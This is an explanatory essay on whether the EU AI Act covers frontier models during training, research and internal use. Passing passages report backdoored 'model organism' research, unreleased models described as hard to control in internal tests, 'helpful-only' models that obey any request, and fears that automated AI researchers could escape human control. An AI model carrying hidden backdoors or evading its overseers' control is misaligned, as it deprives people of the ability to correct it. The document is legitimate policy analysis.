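# The EU AI Act and frontier models still in training

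## How a frontier model is trained and when the AI Act begins to apply

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in steps until August 2028. Most of the rules cover AI systems, meaning finished applications that people use, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Its heaviest duties apply to the companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

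A company works on a frontier model for months before anyone outside can use it, and in that time determines how capable the model will be and, to some extent, how dangerous. The Act ties its duties to the model's release on the Union market and excludes research and development before then, but it also includes a duty to notify the European Commission that can fall due during training. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how these provisions fit together, and so about whether the Commission has any power over a model still in training.

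### From reserved chips to release

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Before training, the developer decides how many parameters the model should have and how much data it should see, and reserves the chips, usually many thousands of specialised processors that must work together for weeks or months. Once it has booked the chips, the developer can work out how large the run will be. The legislators relied on this planning. Recital 112 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote, justifies early notice by the "upfront allocation of compute resources".

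Engineers then train small trial versions of the model to compare settings, because a mistake found halfway through the full run wastes a great deal of money.

The developer then does the main pre-training run, which trains the model on a very large body of data and gives it its general abilities. For a language model, the data are mostly text. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated for trillions of fragments. Engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint is a working model, so the developer can test it, go back to it after a fault, or end training there. Interrupting a run is technically easy but expensive, because the chips stand idle.

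A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a product people would pay for. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Post-training can add substantial capability, and it has no natural end, since developers can continue it long after the public has begun to use the model.

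Internal testing overlaps with all of this. Staff and outside experts measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). Many developers also use the model inside the company before release, for instance to write code. They can then release it as a chatbot, through an application programming interface (API) that lets other firms' software send requests to the model, or as a file of parameters that anyone can download.

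The Act measures a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a developer can estimate it in advance. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, including the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips, working without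 any loss, would need less than twelve days.

### A law about products

*Article 1* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, states that its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's method comes from product regulation. RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, points out that the legislators took the Act's categories of actors, and terms such as "placing on the market", largely from existing EU product law. Product law typically applies once goods reach the market. A toy maker, for example, can build prototypes in its own workshop without having to meet the safety rules that apply to the toys it sells.

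Article 2(1)(a) extends this idea to AI. In the amended text of *Article 2* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, wherever those providers are based. A company in California that offers its model to customers in France falls under the Act just as a Paris company does. The place of training does not matter either. If a company trains a model on chips in Finland and never supplies it to anyone in the Union, Article 2(1)(a) does not make it a provider of that model.

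Three nested definitions in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* determine when the law begins to apply.

- A provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark (Article 3(3)).
- Placing on the market is the "first making available" of the model on the Union market (Article 3(9)).
- Making available is supplying the model for others to distribute or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity" (Article 3(10)). A free model counts as much as a paid one.

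On the plain wording of the AI Act, a developer becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. Article 3 also defines "putting into service", which covers supply for a company's own use, but that definition applies only to AI systems. The Commission interprets placing a model on the market broadly. It counts a first offer through an API, a cloud service, a download page, a chatbot or a phone app, as well as a copy installed on a customer's own machines. It also counts certain kinds of internal use, which is much more contentious.

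According to Recital 97, the duties of providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### The duties, the enforcer and the dates

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* lists the duties for every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, including an account of how it trained and tested the model. It must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

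Article 55 adds obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the copy of the article in law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from its development. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure against attack.

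The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems but not the models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Model providers had duties under the Act for a year before anyone could enforce them. Under Article 113, as ai-act-law.eu gives it, Chapter V, which contains those duties, has applied since 2 August 2025. The article on fines did not apply with it, and the Commission's investigative powers are in a different chapter, which applied from the general date of 2 August 2026. The Commission insisted during that year that the duties were nonetheless real. Providers that had released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. An amending law of July 2026, the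 European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for models, the market definitions or the exclusions for research.

### Which texts bind

Much of the argument about training depends on texts with different legal force. The articles of a regulation bind companies directly. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble before the articles, give the legislators' reasons. They have no binding force by themselves, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union has limited this use. It held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from a law's operative provisions, and in *Deutsches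 Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rank below the recitals. The Commission describes them as not binding on providers and acknowledges that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter in practice because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A company that ignores them should therefore expect a dispute with the only authority that can fine it, though it may still win in court.

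Under the Court's rule, recital 97 cannot cancel any duty that an article imposes before release, and no recital or guideline can bring back into the Act's scope any pre-release development that an article excludes.

### Two readings

On the narrow reading, a developer has no duties under the Act until it places its model on the market. The argument usually starts from Recital 97, and the articles support it. A developer that has released nothing does not meet the definition of a provider. Article 3(63) excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market from the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point from the Act. The European Commission takes much the same position in its general overview of the law, which describes such activities before release as "not subject to this regulation".

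Under this reading, the Commission can still find out how a company trained its model by requesting the documentation under Article 53, which covers the training process. But it can request this only after release, long after the company made its training decisions.

On the wide reading, some duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run if the developer intends the model for the Union market. This reading draws mainly on the guidelines, in which the Commission takes a model's lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run" and expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks continuously throughout that lifecycle. The term "lifecycle" comes from recitals 114 and 115, in which the legislators called for safety and security measures over the model's entire lifecycle.

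Summaries of the guidelines tend to state this more firmly than the guidelines do. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says the duties for any general-purpose model "apply from the start of its pre-training run". The guidelines ask for documentation and a training summary for models that a provider has placed on the market, and use their language about conduct across the lifecycle only for the copyright policy and the systemic-risk duties. They do not explicitly state that a developer can breach Article 55 before releasing anything. However, one passage is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. Under it, companies that on 2 August 2025 were training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk for later release were to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date.

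The wide reading has some support in the articles too. Article 52(1) requires a provider to give notice once it knows that its model *will* cross the 10^25 threshold, a phrase that makes little sense if the duty can arise only after release. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market, which shows at least that the legislators thought a duty could apply before release. Article 55 supports the wide reading less than it appears to, because it names development as a source of risk but does not set the date from which a provider must start assessing that risk.

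The narrow reading seems clearly better for the ordinary duties of Article 53. For the duty to notify, an article of the Act supports the wide reading and appears to conflict with the narrow one. The safety duties of Article 55 fall somewhere between these two cases.

It is easier to tell whether the Act applies when a company continues post-training a model already on sale in Europe. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as development of the same model, whether before or after release. If that is right, the company owes the full set of duties during this training, even on the narrow reading. The company could object that, according to recital 97, fine-tuning may turn an old model into a new one.

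The dispute matters most for the first training run of a new model. Suppose a company starts a large pre-training run in January for a model it means to sell in Europe in the autumn. If the narrow reading is correct, the AI Office has nothing to enforce during the spring and summer, except perhaps the duty to notify, and learns only what the company chooses to share. The guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training, but this is voluntary. If the wide reading is correct, the company already owes a risk assessment in February, and the AI Office can cite that duty when it asks for the assessment. The AI Office's powers during training therefore depend first on how much of a training run counts as the research and development that the Act excludes.

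## Research and development that the Act leaves out

Three provisions keep research and development outside the Act, and they exclude different things. Two are paragraphs of Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, and the third is a clause in the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

- Article 2(8) excludes work. Until someone places an AI system or model on the market or puts it into service, the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on it. Other Union law, such as data protection law, still governs the work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.
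- Article 2(6) excludes the systems and models themselves, "including their output", if they are "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose".
- Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, and its last clause leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

A company that trains a model for profit can rely on Article 2(8) only until it releases the model. Article 2(6) has no time limit and depends on purpose alone, so a model that a laboratory builds and uses only for science stays outside the Act indefinitely. Article 3(63) excludes models under development from the category of general-purpose AI models, which Chapter V regulates. If a model is not yet in that category, it has no provider on whom Articles 53 and 55 could impose duties.

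Articles 2(6) and 2(8) seem to cover general-purpose models, though there is some doubt. Both paragraphs mention AI models, and Article 3(63) begins by defining a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model, so the ordinary meaning of "AI models" includes it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) points out that neither paragraph mentions general-purpose models, for which the Act has a separate exception, but this objection seems weak. Even if a court accepted it, the last clause of the Article 3(63) definition would still take a model in development out of Chapter V.

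Recital 97 excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", but Article 3(63) omits the word "sole". If a court read that word into the article, a model that staff already relied on for everyday work would lose this exclusion before release. This is one of the points in dispute over internal use.

### How the legislators added the exclusions

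The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no exclusion for research. It had no chapter on general-purpose models either, so the clause in Article 3(63) was also added later. Wernick and Meding write that the Commission did not review the law's effect on academic research when it drafted the proposal, and that legal scholars criticised early drafts for the omission. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement that December.

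The Council's version excluded AI systems built solely for science and, in a separate paragraph, research and development on AI systems in general, with no time limit. The Parliament's narrower version excluded research, testing and development only before a system reached the market or went into service, and it did not exclude testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) therefore comes from the Council's text, and Article 2(8) comes mostly from the Parliament's.

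An undated draft from the negotiations, available on the website aiact.algolia.com, has both paragraphs in almost their final form under older numbers. The drafters had already extended them from AI systems to AI models. The exclusion for work before release still covered "research, testing *and* development activity", whereas Article 2(8) has "or". This small change makes it harder to argue that a project must combine all three to qualify.

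The official reasons for the exemption, given in recital 25 (full text in the AI Act Explorer), are that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. The freedom of science is a good reason to exempt a university laboratory but a rather poor one to exempt a company preparing a product. The legislators nonetheless wrote in the same recital that the Act should "also not apply" to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" before release. It would therefore be difficult to confine Article 2(8) to non-commercial research.

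In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It amended Article 2 in three places but left the research exclusions unchanged. Its only changes to Article 3 were to revise the definition of a safety component and add two definitions of company size. The guidelines in which the Commission claims that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run had been public for a year by then. The legislators neither endorsed nor rejected that claim, but their silence is weak evidence of what they thought of it, because the amending law was mainly about delays and paperwork for high-risk systems.

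### Scientific and product-oriented research

Under Recital 25, the Act does not cover models built and used only for scientific research. Product-oriented research is also excluded, but only until the result is placed on the market or put into service. Any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a commercial chatbot is still covered when a chemist uses it to plan experiments.

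Neither the articles nor the recitals define the two kinds of research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter for a legal commentary, draws on REACH, the Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process research means scientific work to develop a product or further develop a substance. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency gives as examples a trial in a pilot plant and an attempt to improve a process already in full-scale production.

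Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would be work at laboratory scale, under controlled conditions, that does not aim at better products. His main example is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault so that they can study that fault. In one experiment, researchers trained models with a backdoor, put them through safety training and checked whether the backdoor remained. Another example is interpretability research, the study of how a model computes its answers. OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to the long-outdated GPT-2's and forced most of their parameters to zero to make their computations easier to trace. Pistillo treats training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems and work on making better use of chips as product-oriented.

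The comparison has weak points, several of which Pistillo concedes. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale. The Large Hadron Collider is far larger than a laboratory instrument, and one of its best-known papers had about 3,000 authors. The General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's main privacy law, has no size limit in its description of scientific research and includes technological development and privately funded research, so a lawyer who borrowed from it instead of REACH would get a much wider exclusion. Purpose is also an unclear test, because a new learning method may begin as theory and end up as the basis of a company's next model, and it is unclear when the work stopped being science.

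Another difficulty is that Article 2(6) sets no numerical limit on the research it excludes, whereas REACH limits its scientific research exemption to less than one tonne of a substance a year. The legislators used FLOP thresholds elsewhere in the Act but not here.

REACH may help the developer of a large pre-training run. That law counts even a trial in full-scale production as research and development. By analogy, the size of a training run would stop it from being *scientific* research but not from being development, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act covers both. But under Article 9 of REACH, a company can carry out product research for five years without registering the substance only if it notifies the agency. Article 2(8) requires nothing of the developer in return for the exclusion.

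### Does a commercial pre-training run fall under Article 2(8)?

The argument that it does has four steps.

1. Training a model is development activity regarding an AI model.
2. Article 2(8) covers development for profit as well as development for science.
3. While the run continues, the developer has neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.
4. Where Article 2(8) applies, no duty in the Act binds the developer as regards that activity.

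If all four hold, a company that trains a model of any size for the European market has no obligations under the Act until it releases the model.

Scale is the main reason to doubt that frontier training runs count as research and development under Article 2(8). A run that occupies thousands of chips for months, with settings that engineers have already tested on small models, looks more like manufacturing than research. The developer also sells the resulting model. Pistillo divides the work before deployment into experiments and planning, pre-training, and post-training, and leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers all of it or only part.

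The wording of Article 2(8) favours excluding all training done before a model is placed on the market. The exclusion covers "any" development activity, with no limit of size, cost or duration. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and if training were not development, a company that trained a model would not have developed it. An opponent could cite Article 57(5), on supervised test programmes called regulatory sandboxes, which lists "development, training, testing and validation" as if training were separate from development. But Article 10(6) refers to the development of high-risk systems without "techniques involving the training of AI models", which makes training one way of developing a system. Even if training counted as manufacturing and so fell outside Article 2(8), the company would still not be a provider, because it would not have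 placed a model on the market.

The second step is the safest, because recital 25 settles it about as clearly as a recital can. Wernick and Meding, who do not want to help large companies, also think the exclusion seems to protect commercial providers' internal research and development. The European Commission's overview, *Scope and objectives*, describes research before release as exempt and does not distinguish companies from universities.

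The third step depends on what the developer does with the model besides training it. Article 2(6) excludes models, but Article 2(8) excludes activity "regarding" a model, so a model is not exempt merely because it is unreleased. Training and testing it are exempt, but using it to run part of the company's business is hard to describe as research, testing or development. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, an ordinary pre-training run stays exempt because nobody is using the model yet, but the exemption would not cover some models that staff use for months before the public can.

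The wide reading is most likely to succeed at the fourth step, because the duty to notify under Article 52(1) can fall due during a training run, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the Act does not apply to the run. Its defenders might add that the Court of Justice generally interprets exceptions strictly. Pistillo, however, argues that Article 2(8) is consistent with the scope that Article 2(1) already sets, and is not really an exception to it. If he is right, the strict interpretation of exceptions would have little relevance to Article 2(8).

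The argument seems sound for the training run itself, except on the duty to notify. But once the company sells the model, it cannot claim that the model is exempt because it came out of exempt work. Recital 25 rules out that claim for AI systems, and Article 2(1)(a) covers the provider of a released model whatever its origins. On this view, a company that kept no proper record of its training would break no rule during the run, but it would be in breach on the day of release, when it must have documentation of how it trained the model. Wernick and Meding conclude that companies have to plan for compliance while they are still doing research.

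### Testing outside the laboratory

The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes testing in real-world conditions from the exclusion. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. A hospital trial of diagnostic software is a clear example. A developer that gives an unreleased model a web browser and lets it act on live websites is arguably also testing in real-world conditions, because a model with tools and permissions is an AI system.

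The consequences for a general-purpose model are less clear. Losing an exclusion does not create a duty, so any duty has to come from another article. Article 60 sets rules for real-world tests, including a testing plan, but they concern high-risk AI systems. The July 2026 amendments extended them to high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, and a new Article 60a allows member states to permit similar tests for a further group of products that includes machinery. Neither article mentions general-purpose models. The clause in Article 3(63) also has no exception for real-world testing.

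A developer that tests an unreleased frontier model on the open internet loses the Article 2(8) research exemption for that test. It may still have no obligations under Chapter V, because the model has not been placed on the market and does not yet meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model. If the system is not high-risk, Article 60 does not apply either. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 have turned this gap from a technical drafting question into a political dispute.

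### Runs that are harder to place

The argument above applies to a company that knows it will sell its model. Article 2(6) does not exempt that company, because its purpose is commercial, but Article 2(8) exempts its work until release.

A company may start a large training run without having decided whether to sell the model, keep it for its own staff, or use it only to generate training data for a smaller one. Article 2(6) probably does not apply, because a model the company might sell was not built specifically for science. Article 2(8) applies without difficulty, because it depends on whether the model has been released, not on what the company intended. The wide reading is harder to apply, because it attaches duties to models that developers intend for the Union market. A company could postpone those duties by delaying its decision or not writing it down. The AI Office would have to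 prove intent from budgets and internal emails, probably before it had the power to request them.

A small model that a company trains to study a failure is the best candidate for Article 2(6) outside universities. Its scale and purpose are unlike those of product development, and it should not matter that the company sells other models. But researchers often fine-tune an existing model because training one from scratch is expensive. If they train a fault into a copy of the company's commercial model, the original was not developed specifically for science. Pistillo notices a version of this problem in the phrase "AI systems or AI models". The "or" might mean that a system purpose-built for science qualifies even if the model inside it was not built for that purpose. He leaves the question open and notes that another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. Until release, the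 company can rely on Article 2(8) instead, as long as the work is still development or testing. Once it publishes the faulty model for other researchers to examine, it matters whether Article 2(6) applies.

Universities face the same difficulty more often. Suppose a research group trains a language model and uploads the parameters so that others can check the results in its paper. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both exempt the group's work during development, but the upload may end both exemptions.

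### The complaint from academic researchers

In a University of Tübingen paper for machine-learning researchers, Wernick and Meding argue that the Act's research exclusions protect academic science too little, whereas the worry about frontier companies is that the exclusions protect them too much. They say the exclusions take no account of publication, which is part of how the field works. Major conferences encourage authors to publish code and models alongside their papers. Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering a system or model that a research team puts into service itself or hands directly to a collaborator, but not one placed on the market for anyone to download, even free of charge. A researcher who follows the custom of the field may therefore become a provider, with a provider's duties.

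Under the Act, supplying a model counts as making it available only if the supply is part of a "commercial activity". Wernick and Meding reject the objection that a university's upload is not commercial. They cite the Commission's *Blue Guide* to product law, under which a non-profit body can act commercially depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. They also note that Article 3(3) allows a public authority to be a provider. Neither point is conclusive. Public bodies can become providers by buying or building systems for their own use, so Article 3(3) is weak evidence that publishing a model with a paper is commercial. The *Blue Guide* also excludes occasional supply by charities and hobbyists, and a single upload by a university group seems closer to that than to a business's activity. A group that releases new versions every few months with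 an industrial partner would find it harder to argue that its uploads are not commercial.

Recital 109 supports an exemption for people who develop or use models for scientific research, but it is only a recital. Pistillo argues that it cannot prevail under the Court's case law because it goes further than Article 2(6) allows. The recital covers people who develop *or* use a model for science, while the article requires both. The freedom of science in the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a more promising argument for researchers, but Wernick and Meding do not accept it because, in their view, the legislators already took account of that freedom when they wrote the exclusions.

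They ask for an amendment or an authoritative interpretation that confirms the freedom to publish. Such releases could carry a label marking them as research that has not yet gone through compliance. Until then, they advise researchers to publish models instead of complete systems, state that the models are solely for research, and restrict their use accordingly. They admit that this advice does not work well for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments neither created a right to publish nor clarified Article 2(6).

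Legislators have reason to be cautious about granting the request. Wernick and Meding themselves warn against interpreting the exclusions so broadly that companies could dilute their obligations, and they treat the research units of large companies such as Google and Meta as borderline cases. A company, like a university, can put a frontier model's parameters online with a scientific paper, and an exclusion for publication would cover that release too unless it were limited to non-commercial research.

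## Models used inside the company or released to a few customers

Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the company released it. On 24 February 2026, staff at Anthropic received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April. The online post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company's statement that it had "come to use [the model] quite broadly", often with less human involvement than it had required for earlier models.

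In late 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some people inside and outside the companies want them to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. If that happens, a law that applies only once a model is released will not cover the strongest models.

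Everyday use of this kind may fall outside the research exclusion in Article 2(8), but that alone does not make the developer a provider with duties under Chapter V.

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators should care about internal use because companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and may let these versions change code or launch training runs. They also point out that a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no single event that marks deployment. That makes it hard to determine when Article 2(8) stops applying.

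### Two sentences in recital 97

Under Recital 97, if a company builds its model into its own AI system and then sells the system or puts it into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Under the same recital, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as people's rights are not affected.

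In its guidelines, the European Commission turned this exception into a rule about when duties apply. The last of its nine examples of placing a model on the market is a model that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential for a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. This is a natural inference from the recital but not a necessary one, because the recital describes a case in which no duties apply, and duties need not apply in every other case.

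The example is the only one of the nine that does not mention the Union market. The Commission adds that each example needs a case-by-case assessment, in line with the definitions in Article 3 and the *Blue Guide* to product law. This matters for internal use because the *Blue Guide* describes making a product available as involving an offer or agreement between at least two persons, and a company that uses its own model has made no offer to anyone.

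The recital's next sentence states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A regulator could argue that this overrides the exception for internal processes, so that the developer of a frontier model would have obligations however it used the model. But "relevant" may mean only the obligations that already apply, and a recital cannot make a company a provider if it does not meet the definition in Article 3(3). The Commission did not adopt the regulator's reading in its list, which applies the same test to all general-purpose models.

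### Four ways to bring an internal system under the Act

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests four possible interpretations of Article 2(1) under which the Act could cover internal use, but he treats the question as open. All four concern AI systems, meaning a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do useful work.

The most direct argument that the Act covers internal use relies on the term "putting into service". Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supply "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A company that gives its employees a coding assistant it has built seems to meet this definition. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the users are customers or staff. The argument is strong for a company whose engineers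 work in the Union.

Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as "placing on the market". This requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, which he argues need not involve a sale. The *Blue Guide* describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 Union regulation on deforestation extends it to goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". But the deforestation regulation seems to weaken his argument, because its drafters would not have needed to mention own use if the ordinary meaning already covered it. The AI Act mentions own use in its definition of putting into service, but not in its definition of placing on the market. Pistillo also has doubts, because his reading would leave very little difference between the two terms.

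Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers established or located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. An employer could fall under this provision if staff in its Paris office use an internal system from California. That would be of little help to the AI Office, though, because Chapter V places no duties on deployers.

The broadest basis for applying the Act is Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the Union when people use their system's output inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system at home and shares the results with its European staff. The provision's limits are unclear. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. If a mathematician in Bonn who builds on the proof counts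 as using the system's output in the Union, the Act would apply to almost any system whose results someone publishes.

### From the system to the model

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply only to providers of models, so an internal system can fall under the Act without triggering them. Pistillo relies on recital 97 to argue that these duties also apply when a company uses its own model in such a system.

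1. The models that frontier companies use internally are usually general-purpose models.
2. To be useful, a model needs tools and permissions, so the company builds it into an AI system.
3. The company puts that system into service when its staff begin to use it.
4. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market.

The first three steps are plausible. Google, for example, has used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models, to improve its data centres, chip design and AI training. Kwon and Casper accept the argument and conclude that the Act would cover most internal models that do operational work.

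The fourth step is the weak one because Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, and the definition in Article 3(11) apply "putting into service" only to systems, although the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) also use the term for models. Article 3 also defines placing on the market as supply on the Union market. Pistillo therefore has to rely on recital 97. He cites a judgment in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may "cast light" on the meaning of a rule. Yet he rejects a similar use of recital 109, arguing that it cannot widen the exemption for science beyond the wording of Article 2(6). A court might treat the two recitals differently, since "placed on the market" leaves more room for interpretation than Article 2(6) does, but his reliance on recital 97 is not obviously safer than the argument he rejects.

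The recital's sentence on internal processes is also a problem for Pistillo's view. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception still applies when a company has built its model into a system and put the system into service. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but doesn't account for it in his conclusion. On his view, nearly every internal system brings its model under the Act unless the company built it purely for science. The Commission's test is narrower and fits the whole recital better.

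His argument from consequences is stronger. If the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems that use weak, specialised models and miss those that use the strongest. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that the Act still covers the systems and that only the duties on models do not apply. But covering the systems would make little practical difference to a coding assistant, because most of the Act's requirements for systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment.

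### When staff and servers are in the United States

Most of these arguments depend on a connection with the Union, and the best-known frontier companies are American. Suppose that engineers in San Francisco use an unreleased model on servers in Texas. Article 2(1)(a) can cover a provider established outside the Union, but internal use counts only if the company has put the system into service in the Union. Pistillo leaves the meaning of "in the Union" open and gives staff in European offices as the clearest case. The *Blue Guide*, which he cites on this point, refers to "first use within the Union by the end user", which does not include use by engineers in San Francisco.

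A company with a European office could probably stay outside this provision by denying employees there access to the model, and would lose little by doing so. The provision's reach is less clear when the system runs on servers in Finland and the engineers using it are in California, but the *Blue Guide*'s emphasis on the user suggests that the system would also fall outside it.

An American system may fall within the scope of the Act because someone in Europe uses its output, but the model inside it stays outside Chapter V. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only when its provider makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3 defines both terms with reference to the Union. A system that runs in California and sends its output to Europe meets neither definition.

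The Commission's example avoids part of the difficulty because it depends on third parties and people whose rights are at stake, not on where the company's employees work. Its best defence is that a European customer who buys a service that depends on a model is in substance receiving the model. This argument works well when the model answers the customer's requests, but less well when the model wrote some of the service's code a month ago, just as a toy maker does not place its moulding machine on the market by selling the toys.

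### Models that write code or help to train their successors

Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. An unreleased model might, for example, maintain the software behind a chatbot sold in Europe. Maintenance is essential to the service, but that model may not be, since an older one could do the work less well. Recital 97 uses the word "essential" to describe the process, which supports the Commission's reading. But the wording would also cover a model that runs the company's payroll, and the guidelines do not explain how close the connection to the customer must be.

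The rights test is easier to apply in some cases. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan to have Grok, his company's model, read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. A company could do this with a model it never offered to anyone. If the ranking affected the privacy or free expression of users in the EU, the Commission would have a fairly strong argument that the Act's duties applied to the model.

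A model that helps to train its successor raises a more serious safety concern but fits the Act less well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Some researchers fear that such systems could speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the results. Article 2(6) would probably not exempt the model, because improving a commercial product is not purely scientific research. But the model's work is not essential to any service that the company now provides and need not affect anybody's rights, so it closely fits the Commission's test for a purely internal process.

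The last clause of Article 3(63) may also protect the company, because it does not require the research to be about the excluded model. Read literally, it covers a model used as a tool to develop another. The main argument against this reading is based on the Act's purpose. Recital 110 lists models that train other models among the risks that concerned the legislators, and it would be strange if the Act did not cover that risk where it is most likely to arise. This is a good reason to amend the text, but perhaps not enough to override it.

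### Claude Mythos and its selected partners

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The recipients were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, POLITICO interviewed officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

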